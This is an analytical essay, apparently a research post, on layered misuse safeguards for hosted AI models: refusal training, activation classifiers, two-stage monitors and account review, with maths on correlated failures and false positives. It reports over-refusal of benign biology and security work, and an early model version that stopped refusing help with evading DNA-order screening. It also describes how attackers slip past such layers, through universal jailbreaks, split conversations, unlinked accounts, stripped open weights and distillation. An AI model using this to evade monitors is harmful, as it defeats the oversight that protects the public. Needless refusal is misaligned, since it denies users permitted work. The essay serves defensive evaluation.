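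FAR.AI's price also leaves out the cost of getting caught. It covers only the model's processing, but the modelled attacker sends 103 openly dangerous requests to confirm a single technique. If the developer bans each account after 20 such requests, the attacker needs six accounts to finish one test.

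## How the layers work, and whether they fail together

An attacker who gets a dangerous answer out of a hosted model has usually beaten several safeguards at once. If most attacks that get past one safeguard also get past the others, several layers give little more protection than one.

### One request through OpenAI's stack

Suppose a user without trusted access asks GPT-5.6 Sol, working as an agent, to search another company's live servers for flaws and chain several together to break in. OpenAI prohibits this and trains Sol to refuse it. The refusal is part of the model's normal reply, so this layer adds no delay and needs no second model. Its drawbacks are the additional training and any refusals of harmless requests.

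If Sol starts to comply, the activation classifiers may catch it. To produce each word, a model computes a large array of numbers, called activations, and some patterns in them suggest that harmful text is coming. When a classifier detects such a pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, then blocks or resumes the reply. An innocent user sees only a pause. The classifiers probably add little computation, because they use numbers the model already computes. But the patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each one. It fitted them to Sol and Terra but not to Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and it applies the pausing system only to higher-risk uses.

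Every conversation on all three models also goes through a two-stage monitor. Fast topical classifiers check whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or computer security, without judging whether it is dangerous. If any classifier flags the conversation, the safety reasoner assigns the reply to a category in OpenAI's threat taxonomy and blocks it if that category is high-risk. The monitor should stop the request to break into a company's servers even if Sol is willing to help.

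The safety reasoner resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that OpenAI released for anyone to download. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety*, those models read a written policy each time they judge something, whereas an ordinary classifier infers the policy from labelled examples, so a developer can change the rules by editing a document. However, the models need a lot of computing and don't always beat a classifier trained on a large dataset.

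The amount of compute the reasoner needs is a good reason for having two stages. Suppose the reasoner uses 100 units of compute to judge a message, a topical classifier uses 1, and the classifier flags 2% of messages. Sending every message to the reasoner would use 100 units per message. Running the classifier on every message and sending only the flagged ones to the reasoner would use an average of 3.

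OpenAI doesn't publish how much delay any layer adds or what it costs to run. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra does mention the "significant compute cost" of monitoring all of the model's tool use. That monitor looks for actions the user never asked for, not for misuse, but its cost suggests that monitoring everything is expensive even for OpenAI. The safeguards also burden users. OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and it lets blocked users retry on a less capable model.

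In the slowest layer, automated systems, and sometimes people, look across an account's past conversations for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. They can't take back an answer, but they can restrict or ban the account before it gets many more.

OpenAI kept this design for Astra in September, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, still describes the approach as defence in depth.

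### How other developers divide the work

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its verification programmes and, through a security product, to its enterprise customers. If the two models share all their weights, the safeguards that differ must sit outside the trained network, where Anthropic can remove them for some customers without retraining anything. Anthropic has published research on such outer layers under the name Constitutional Classifiers. It charges the same for both products, so the prices don't show what the safeguards cost to run.

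OpenAI also loosens its outer layers for vetted users. But it has trained Astra itself to refuse more requests when an account looks risky, so the outer layers account for only part of the difference in how users are treated. FAR.AI's tests showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 also have filters that act before the model answers.

All these developers therefore combine a model that refuses harmful requests with software that monitors it. They differ in how much they rely on each, and fewer layers may apply to customers with verified access than to the public.

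### Which parts count as separate layers

OpenAI's stack has fewer separate chances to stop an attack than it has components. The safety reasoner checks a conversation only after a topical classifier has flagged it, so this two-stage monitor blocks a harmful reply only if both stages work. If the topical classifiers flag 95% of harmful replies and the reasoner correctly classifies 90% of those, the monitor blocks 85.5%, less than either stage would catch alone.

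The loss is acceptable because a topical classifier that could block requests would shut out every biology student. Adding a second topical classifier helps, since a flag from either is enough, but it can't catch anything the reasoner lets through. Counting the whole monitor as one layer is safest when multiplying miss rates.

The layers also don't all enforce the same rules. OpenAI uses the monitor to withhold some dual-use help that it hasn't trained the model to refuse, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. The model is supposed to answer those requests, so only the monitor can stop the answer in real time. If the monitor misses a fifth of these requests, that fifth will get through however good the refusal training is.

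### Why refusal training isn't enough

In refusal training, the developer gives the model many requests and adjusts it until it reliably responds the way the developer wants. For biology, OpenAI combines real user conversations with synthetic and partly synthetic ones based on threat scenarios. For computer security, it has added simulated agent tasks, in which the model must learn to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful text. It also trains the model on jailbreaks.

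All this gives the model a strong tendency to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will. The network that has to resist the attacker's message also processes it, so a good enough message can change the network's behavior. Without its outer layers, Sol refused only 5.8% of a set of biology jailbreaks that attacker models had written to beat earlier GPT models.

Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests can also make it refuse fewer harmful ones. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI raised the score for answering harmless biology requests from 0.917 to 0.989, but the score for safely handling the most severe requests fell from 0.958 to 0.943. Astra then scored 0.998 on severe requests, while its score on harmless ones dropped only slightly, to 0.978, so the trade-off isn't fixed. But OpenAI has to balance the two again for each new model, and it can get the balance wrong.

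It did go wrong in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives results for several configurations of the model on the same benchmark, which tests whether an agent will help someone get round the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA:

| Configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused or blocked |
|---|---|
| No biology safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |
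| Early version, biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, biology classifiers off | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier pre-release models that SecureBio had tested with their classifiers off, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of these requests. The early GPT-6.2 version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but as SecureBio points out, that help could still apply to a dangerous sequence. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, eleven days before the public release.

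A test of the finished product would have missed that the model had almost stopped refusing, because the classifiers blocked every request in every production configuration. The lack of refusals could have helped an attacker who had a way past the classifiers, or someone who stole the account of a trusted customer for whom OpenAI had switched the classifiers off. SecureBio says it wants the model itself to refuse as well because of jailbreaks and trusted access.

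OpenAI adjusted what both GPT-6.2 models refuse after their resistance to jailbreaks fell, according to a passage of the GPT-6.2 card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Multiplying the misses

The usual argument for several layers is a multiplication. Suppose the model's refusals, the monitor and account-level review each miss 20% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss

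0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8% of attacks. If they all fail on the same attacks, 20% get through, 25 times as many, and the second and third layers add nothing.

Real stacks fall somewhere between these extremes, and a small group of difficult attacks can move them much closer to the worse one. Suppose each layer misses 92% of the hardest tenth of attacks and 12% of the rest. Each layer still misses 20% overall, and on any particular attack the layers still fail independently of each other. But 7.9% of attacks get past all three layers, ten times the 0.8% that multiplying the overall miss rates gives, and nearly all of those come from the hardest tenth. An attacker who finds out which attacks are in that tenth will use only those and get through 78% of the time.

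For two layers that each miss a share p of attacks, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures: 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With p at 20%, independent layers both miss 4%. A correlation of only 0.25 doubles that to 8%. A developer who cuts each layer's miss rate from 20% to 15% but lets the correlation rise from 0 to 0.25 ends up with slightly worse protection than before, at 5.4%, even though both layers improved.

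### Where shared failures come from

Layers can fail together because they share training data. If the model's refusals and a classifier are trained on the same examples, a kind of attack missing from those examples will be new to both. In biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers and offline systems, which should at least keep the layers from picking up the same accidental quirks. But it doesn't say whether it also keeps the training examples separate, and two training runs on the same examples would probably share many blind spots. OpenAI doesn't claim to train the layers separately for computer security.

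Shared policy wording is harder to fix. A gap in it can let a dangerous answer reach the user even when every layer works as intended. If OpenAI's policies overlook some dangerous technique, the model won't have been trained to refuse it, the safety reasoner will have no category for it, and the account reviewers will have no violations to add up.

Developers also tend to build monitors from language models similar to the one being guarded and trained on much the same text, so wording that misleads one may well mislead the other. Using another company's model as the monitor might help, but probably less than one would hope, because in the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 often beat other companies' models too.

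Activation classifiers might fail on the same attacks as the model, or they might catch some of the attacks it misses. They depend on the model's internal representation of the conversation, so if an attack leads the model to represent a dangerous request as harmless, the activations may look harmless too. But a model can't give useful help with a disguised request unless it has in some sense identified what the request is, and the activations might show this even when the text doesn't. This second effect seems likely to help against disguised requests, but much less against false stories about who is asking. OpenAI has published no test that separates the two effects.

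OpenAI's figures for the GPT-5.6 monitor allow a rough calculation of how much the misses of its prompt and reply checks overlap. OpenAI reports recall, the share of truly harmful cases that the monitor flags, for prompts, for replies and overall. The calculation assumes that "overall" means the monitor flagged either the prompt or the reply. In biology, the reply check missed 10.3% of cases, and the prompt check caught about half of those. If the two checks had failed independently, it would have caught 87.7% of them. In computer security, the reply check missed 20.2% of cases, and the prompt check caught about one in 25 of those, compared with about three in four if the checks had failed independently.

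OpenAI doesn't define "overall", so this reading could be wrong. The same monitor also runs both checks on the same conversation, so there is no reason to expect them to be independent. Still, if this reading is right, then in computer security, checking the prompt adds almost nothing to checking the reply, although each check has respectable results when measured alone.

### What changes over a hundred turns

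A long task gives even a poor monitor many chances to catch an attacker. If the monitor misses each harmful turn with probability 0.95, independently, and one block ends the task, an attacker who needs 100 turns will finish about 0.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 100). The same monitor would look useless in a test made up of single questions, where it would miss 95% of the harmful ones.

With a universal jailbreak, the turns are no longer independent, because a technique that gets past the safeguards at one turn will probably get past them at the next. In the extreme case, where a technique works at every turn or at none, the same 95% pass rate means that 95% of tasks finish.

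A few such techniques can invalidate the calculation. Suppose one attacker in ten has a jailbreak that gets through 99.9% of turns, and the other nine get through about 94.5%. The average is still 95%, but about 9% of tasks now finish, nearly sixteen times as many as before, and almost all of them belong to the attacker with the jailbreak.

Before repairs, blocking cut the success of OpenAI's best automated jailbreak on CyberGym from 83.0% of tasks to 10.0%. Two different patterns of blocking could explain this. If a task takes 200 tool calls and any block ends it, blocking a random 1% of the calls would produce roughly that drop. So would blocking that stopped the jailbreak completely on most tasks and never on the others. In the first case, an attacker who could resume after a block would finish almost every task. In the second, resuming wouldn't help, and the engineers would need to find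 out what the unprotected tasks have in common. Data on when the blocks came in each task would show which case it was, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

False positives also accumulate for honest users over long tasks. A monitor that wrongly blocks one harmless turn in a thousand will interrupt nearly 10% of legitimate 100-turn tasks, if its errors are independent. An administrator who gives a model a day's work on her own servers will notice a false-positive rate that someone asking single questions would not. As models take on longer jobs, developers have to make their monitors more accurate to keep the share of interrupted jobs the same.

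### When the model leaves the provider's servers

The monitor, the account review and the bans depend on the developer running the model. Someone who downloads the weights of an open model gets only the refusal training. In the example with three layers that each miss 20%, the share of attacks that get through rises from 0.8% to 20%. It can then approach 100%, because a little further training is generally enough to remove the refusals.

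A company that hosts an open model for customers can put the outer layers back, which is easier now that OpenAI has published gpt-oss-safeguard, but an attacker who runs the model at home will leave them off.

People can also copy a model's abilities without having its weights. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes people who train a second model on a leading model's answers without permission, so that the copy gains some of the original's skill without its safeguards. The copy may learn skills useful for attacks from many harmless answers about coding and defence. Layers that judge single replies would miss this, because each reply is harmless.

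OpenAI concentrates on protecting the model's private reasoning, which is especially valuable as training material. In an internal test, strong automated attackers recovered that reasoning an average of 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra under its first safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra under the updated ones. Protecting the reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but can't prevent copying altogether, because customers must be able to read the answers they pay for.

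### The results that are missing

To measure the correlation between two layers, a developer can run the same set of attacks against both and record which ones each layer misses. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, the model fails to refuse 200 and the monitor fails to flag 200. If both miss the same 40 attacks, the layers look independent. If both miss the same 120, the correlation is 0.5, and three times as many attacks get through as expected from multiplying the two miss rates.

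No public report on GPT-5.6 or Astra contains such a count. SecureBio's results come closest, since they cover the same requests with the classifiers on and off. But the production safeguards blocked every request, so there were no joint failures to count, and the benchmark doesn't include jailbreaks. The CyberGym figures show how often one attack got past the blocking after it had already worked on the model, but there is no matching figure for attacks that the model resists to compare this with.

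The data very likely exist. The firms that attacked GPT-5.6 could see the classifiers' labels in real time, and those that attacked Astra got feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the stack. OpenAI also asked the Astra testers for the full record of their attacks so that its engineers could reproduce them.

OpenAI has a fair reason to withhold some of this, because a full breakdown would show attackers which layer is weakest against which kind of attack. It reserves details that might help attackers for an internal safeguards report. Publishing a single number for each pair of layers, or just the share of attacks that beat both, would reveal much less and still let outsiders check whether training the biology layers separately has made their failures less alike.

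## What real-time classifiers can and cannot tell apart

A real-time classifier scores a conversation, and the developer's system blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Better training makes the score more accurate, but the score can reflect only what is in the conversation.

### Building a classifier from a written policy

Anthropic built the first well-documented system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). Its design starts with a "constitution" that lists in ordinary language what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed topics include school chemistry and the properties of household products.

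A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team creates more examples by translating and rephrasing these and by adding known jailbreak techniques. It also adds attacks from automated red-teaming and a large pool of harmless conversations collected from contractors. If the policy changes, the team can edit the lists and generate a new training set, which is much quicker than collecting and labelling real conversations.

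The 2025 system had two classifiers, one for the user's message and one for the model's reply. After the model generated each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful. It had to do this early because text can't be taken back once it has reached the user.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without wrongly refusing too many harmless requests. For example, the system could refuse at most 5% of single-message requests in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

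Moving a threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other, while better training can reduce both. Classifiers generally caught more jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate when they were larger or were trained on more data or more varied examples. Sharma and colleagues also found that listing permitted topics was essential for limiting wrong refusals. A classifier trained only on examples of dangerous chemistry may learn to block harmless chemistry too.

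### Two versions of the first system

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. They had to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

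None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to, but a bug let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the reply. The most successful participant answered six questions in full detail across all of their reports.

The best attacks mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to cover many points in the marking guide. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. The grader did not reliably distinguish general knowledge from practical help, and a classifier has to make the same distinction.

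The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a product. The team then built a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more than the model alone on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. This version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

But this version covered only chemical weapons and did not undergo the prototype's human red-teaming, so the thousands of hours of red-teaming and the 0.38% apply to different systems. With the prototype's broader weapons policy, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also blocked more of a sample of the participants' old attacks than the prototype did, but the participants had designed those attacks to beat the prototype.

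In that sample, about 14% of the attacks got past the model's own refusal training. Adding the message classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the reply classifier reduced it to 0.5%, so the reply classifier stopped about three quarters of the remaining attacks. OpenAI's figures for computer security suggested much more overlap between its checks on prompts and replies.

### The successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system. Further testing had found attacks in which the request and the reply each looked harmless on its own. These attacks could also weaken the model. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference between the two suggested that attackers could find others that weakened the model less.

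Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the reply together with the request. It used 50% more compute than the two earlier classifiers, so the team looked for ways to run it less often.

The final design starts with an activation classifier, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers the model has already computed. In one example, this takes about 380,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model takes about 8 billion. The activation classifier passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

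The activation classifier is trained to judge unfinished replies, but two replies may open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns dangerous. If training counted every token equally, the score for that opening would drift towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the tokens where the classifier is most confident of harm. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word is less likely to stop a reply.

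They compared four designs. A serious weakness here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
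| The same approach with a cheaper first stage | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Activation classifier, then a separate classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final design is clearly much cheaper to run than the old one. If the old design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the final one would add less than 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain. People made about 198,000 attempts to break the final design over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. If the final design were as weak as the one above it in the table, 198,000 attempts would still turn up one weakness or none nearly half the time. Anthropic therefore made the system much cheaper without an obvious loss of security, but the result doesn't establish that the final design is harder to break than the previous one.

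Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third design with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty was also not the hardest possible test.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. A better comparison is the 0.073% rate for the old kind of design in their own table. On that basis, wrong refusals may have fallen by about a third, and the two middle designs refused even less.

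The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial that began in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. It covers every query they would have refused, including any that were harmful. Anthropic was using the final design to guard Sonnet 4.5 when the paper came out in January 2026. It has since released several newer models, whose classifiers may differ.

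The paper also gives some evidence on whether activation classifiers miss the same attacks as other safeguards. On jailbreak attempts, the activation classifier's scores matched a separate classifier's scores less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the activation classifier with a separate one worked better than either alone. The team chose the combination's weights using the same attacks it tested on, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. This supports using both kinds of classifier. Because the comparison was only between classifiers, it doesn't show whether the activation classifier catches attacks that the model itself fails to refuse.

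### What OpenAI's recall figures measure

OpenAI reports that its monitor for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of the harmful cases in its biology test and 80.6% of those in computer security. These figures don't measure the share of all misuse that the monitor catches on the live service.

OpenAI built the test from deliberately difficult cases that outside experts and its own staff had checked. Some were borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic. Others came from the team that investigates misuse, and OpenAI wrote synthetic examples to cover behaviour it had not seen in real use.

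The monitor probably does better on ordinary harmful requests, many of which are blunt. It could do worse against a skilled attacker, who will keep looking for the cases it misses. The test also can't include real misuse that nobody at OpenAI has noticed, which is likely to be harder than average for the monitor to catch.

Recall also means little without the false-positive rate, which OpenAI doesn't publish. A monitor that flagged every conversation would have a recall of 100%.

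OpenAI says the reasoning part of the monitor performs about as well for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra as it did for GPT-5.5. Astra is much better at computer attacks than either earlier model, so a missed case could now do more damage. OpenAI improved other safeguards in the meantime, especially Astra's own refusals.

Academic tests often allow far more false alarms than a product could. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitors at false-positive rates of up to 10%, which is 200 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final design refused. A monitor with good recall at a 10% rate may catch much less at a rate customers would accept.

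Even a carefully chosen threshold can perform differently on new data. The benchmark set thresholds on one set of conversations and agent runs, then tested them on another. One monitor was meant to flag about 10% of the harmless cases, but it flagged 1.3% of them and caught only 54% of the harmful ones. Developers have the same problem whenever their users start doing something new.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* also records when each monitor first raises a flag. When the timing was wrong, the flag nearly always came before the harmful part began. Recall counts all these early flags as successes, and they may be useful because the system can stop the conversation in time. But an early flag may also mean that the monitor reacted to the topic and would have flagged a harmless conversation that started the same way.

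### Rare harm and false alarms

If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a monitor with the 80.6% recall that OpenAI reports for computer security would catch about 81 of them and miss 19. With an assumed false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 13 would be correct.

In general, the share of flags that are correct is

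h × r / (h × r + (1 − h) × f),

where h is the share of conversations that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. When harm is rare, f matters far more than r. Perfect recall would raise the share of correct flags only to one in 11. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would leave 100 false alarms for the same 81 correct flags, so nearly half of the flags would be right.

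A second check can clear many of the innocent conversations. Suppose a slower monitor reviews the 1,081 flagged conversations, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the rest. About 73 harmful conversations and 10 innocent ones remain. But the innocent conversations it reviews already looked suspicious, so it will probably make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic. If it wrongly confirms 20% of them, 200 innocent conversations remain and only about a quarter of its decisions to block are right.

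How much these false positives matter depends on what the system does after flagging a conversation. Pausing 1,000 innocent conversations in a million for a few seconds does little harm, but banning 1,000 innocent users to stop 81 guilty ones would be indefensible in most circumstances.

False alarms also affect some users much more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in wrong refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their activation classifier flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. As an extreme case, suppose one query in 1,000 comes from a chemist and only chemists are wrongly refused. With an overall false-positive rate of 0.05%, the system would wrongly refuse half of their queries. Developers should therefore publish false-positive rates for the professions most likely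 to trigger the safeguards, as well as the average for all traffic.

### Mistakes that no threshold can remove

A classifier gives the same score to a defender and an attacker who send the same request, so it has to block both or help both. (A user can state a purpose, but a malicious user can state the same one.)

The developer then has to decide whether the request is worth answering for the whole group of people who send it. If a share q of them are malicious, blocking is worthwhile when

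q × H > (1 − q) × B,

where H is the expected harm from helping one malicious sender and B is the benefit of helping one legitimate sender. If one sender in 1,000 is malicious, the harm from one has to outweigh the benefit to 999 others. That could easily be true of detailed help with a pandemic pathogen, but is unlikely for most other requests. It is a good reason for the strictest classifiers to concentrate on a few subjects.

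Nobody knows H very precisely. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial that found no statistically significant overall benefit from AI help for novices doing laboratory work relevant to virology. But many people in both groups failed to complete the work, which made a benefit harder to detect, and there were signs of improvement on some steps. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what a current model would add.

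Reading the request and reply together helps a classifier detect danger that appears only in the combination, but it doesn't help when a user splits a harmful project between conversations. OpenAI has given Astra's monitors more context across conversations for accounts it considers high-risk. Extending this to everyone would cost more and mean examining far more innocent people's history, and the monitors would still miss work that users did elsewhere.

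A third difficulty is that policy lines often divide ordinary professional work. OpenAI allows a person to use GPT-5.6 to look for flaws in code, but prohibits long autonomous searches for flaws and chained attacks on other people's live systems. A permitted step and a prohibited one may be technically identical, differing only in how long the agent has been running or who owns the server.

### What BioTIER tests

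SecureBio created the BioTIER benchmark to measure which biology requests models refuse. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand. Models should refuse 398 of them for the general public and answer the other 144. A jury of three AI models decides by majority whether each response counts as a refusal. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, replacing the requested information with general background also counts as a refusal.

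On this test, Astra refused 82.9% of the designated requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%. Astra allowed 95.3% of the benign requests, compared with 99% for Sol. If each prompt counts once, Astra refused about 66 more designated requests than Sol and about five more benign ones.

The benchmark makes this tradeoff look better than it would in real traffic, because a far larger share of its prompts should be refused. If benign biology questions outnumbered high-risk ones by 1,000 to one and the same rates held, Astra would block more than 200 extra benign questions for each extra high-risk request it refused. This calculation certainly overstates how many benign questions Astra would block in practice, because BioTIER's benign set deliberately includes questions close to the boundary. Five prompts are also too few to measure the increase with any precision.

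Astra failed to refuse about 68 of the 398 designated prompts, or 17.1%. Only 249 of the 398 concern what SecureBio considers the highest-risk information. The other 149 cover dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues want models to withhold from the public but share with verified scientists. The published total doesn't show how many of the failures came from each group. OpenAI's policy may also allow some requests that SecureBio would refuse. The score therefore depends on both how accurately Astra's safeguards work and how closely OpenAI and SecureBio agree on what to refuse.

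The tests also covered the whole product, and OpenAI had strengthened the model's own refusals at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the classifiers alone. BioTIER's questions don't use jailbreaks, so a high score shows that the safeguards can detect a dangerous subject but doesn't show that they can withstand an attacker.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that 52 models varied widely in how many of the requests designated for refusal they refused, from under 10% to almost 100%. Even the strictest models answered at least 75% of the benign prompts. Safer models tended to refuse more benign questions, but a developer can sometimes improve safety without this tradeoff. Within three months, Google added refusals outside the Gemini 3.1 Pro model itself, which raised its refusal score by almost 30% with no effect on the benign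 questions.

Most of the wrong refusals were of questions on topics close to a dangerous subject. SecureBio concludes that a clearer definition of dangerous knowledge would probably help. It should reduce refusals of questions the classifier wrongly treats as dangerous, but it will still block legitimate researchers whose questions fall within the definition.

### Refusals that follow the wording

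Other tests are less favourable. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* argues that safeguards respond to the wording of a request more than to the biology behind it. A routine task can be refused because it contains alarming words, while a task with a hidden hazard is allowed. LatchBio makes software for biology research, so it has a commercial interest in fewer refusals.

The benchmark has 61 routine research tasks and 46 that conceal a biological hazard. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The test couldn't show whether the classifiers, the models or some other safeguard caused this pattern.

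Both results can be right. SecureBio asked direct questions, most of which name their subject. LatchBio gave agents longer tasks in which the hazard was not obvious from the wording. Safeguards that rely heavily on wording would do well on the first test and badly on the second. But SecureBio varied the tone, length and directness of its prompts to make keyword matching harder, so wording is unlikely to explain all of its results.

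A single refusal rate, such as 30%, doesn't show whether a model reacts to increasing risk or refuses some topics whatever the request. To distinguish the two, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 sets of three prompts. Each set keeps the framing of the task the same and changes only the level of risk, from benign to borderline to dual-use.

None of these scores measures how much harm a wrong refusal does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* makes this point about BioTIER, and it applies equally to Anthropic's traffic figures. Refusing a student's homework question, which wastes a minute, counts the same as refusing a hospital laboratory during an outbreak, which could do serious harm.

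### Blocked work in computer security

GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards may block ten times more "potentially harmful" activity than earlier ones, but it's unclear how much of that activity was actually harmful. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 100 conversations in a million, the new ones block 1,000, and only 100 of the million are harmful. At least 900 of the 1,000 blocked conversations would then be harmless. The real figures could be much better, but the tenfold increase alone doesn't show that.

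OpenAI has also warned that Astra's safeguards may interrupt tasks on which an agent works for a long time.

In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, Astra completed 7.4% of tasks that involved attacking a system to test its defences under the ordinary safeguards, and 76.9% under the looser safeguards for vetted users. The ordinary safeguards therefore prevented about nine tenths of the testing work that Astra could otherwise have done. For Sol, the figures were 8% and 66%. Many of these blocks are probably deliberate and would remain with a more accurate classifier, because OpenAI's policy is to withhold such work from people it hasn't vetted.

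## What account-level review adds, and where it is blind

A security tester and a burglar may send the same message, but a developer who reviews whole accounts may be able to tell them apart by their last few hundred messages. The developer can also stop the person rather than just block one message, which matters if serious misuse takes as many steps as OpenAI expects.

### From a flag to a ban

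OpenAI's process starts with monitors that check individual conversations. When an account reaches a set level of risk in biology and chemistry or in computer security, OpenAI may send it for a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, human review. Besides clear violations, OpenAI may also act against dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits or repeated requests for biological help specific enough to act on.

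OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, prompt the user to apply for trusted access, withdraw the most advanced biology or cybersecurity functions, or, in more worrying cases, suspend or ban the account. OpenAI doesn't disclose the thresholds, which vary between products and change over time.

Some of these responses take effect quickly. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.6, an account with many recent requests that look risky may get extra checks on every request for a while, even those unrelated to biology or security. New risky activity extends this period. The checks can cover ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so what someone does in one can slow them down in the other. OpenAI also says that a user who sees a notice about these checks has not necessarily broken any rule.

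Astra's stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk rules out most of the dual-use security help that the standard policy allows. Wrongly putting a researcher on this setting does less harm than wrongly banning them, because they keep the rest of the service. OpenAI can therefore justify the setting on much weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

### Why counting flags works

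Suppose a poor monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of a normal user's messages and correctly flags only 20% of an attacker's, far lower recall than OpenAI reports on single conversations. After 100 messages, the normal user still has only 0.1 flags on average, while the attacker has 20.

If each message has the same chance p of a flag, independently of the others, the chance that an account with n messages collects at least three flags is

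1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1) − [n(n − 1)/2] × p²(1 − p)^(n−2).

A developer who reviews every account with at least three flags will review about 1.5 in 10,000 normal accounts and miss fewer than one attacker in ten million. If the developer reviewed every account with at least one flag, it would review nearly 10% of normal accounts.

Suppose a million accounts each send 100 messages, and 100 of those accounts belong to attackers. The monitor raises about 2,000 correct flags and 100,000 false ones, so about one flag in 50 comes from an attacker. The three-flag rule selects all 100 attackers and about 150 normal users, so two in five of the selected accounts belong to attackers. People could read through these 250 accounts, which would hardly be possible with 102,000 flagged messages.

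In practice, false alarms are less independent than this. A novelist who spends an afternoon asking about poisons may get three flags from one misunderstanding, and a developer who counts flagged messages will treat them as three pieces of evidence. Counting flagged conversations or flagged days instead would avoid some of these mistakes.

### Who counts as one user

The calculation works only if the developer knows that the 100 messages came from the same person. If it can't link them, it has 100 records of one message each, and none can reach three flags. The attacker's 20 flags are then mixed in with 100,000 false ones. The developer could lower the threshold to one flag, but then only one flag in 50 would be right, as before.

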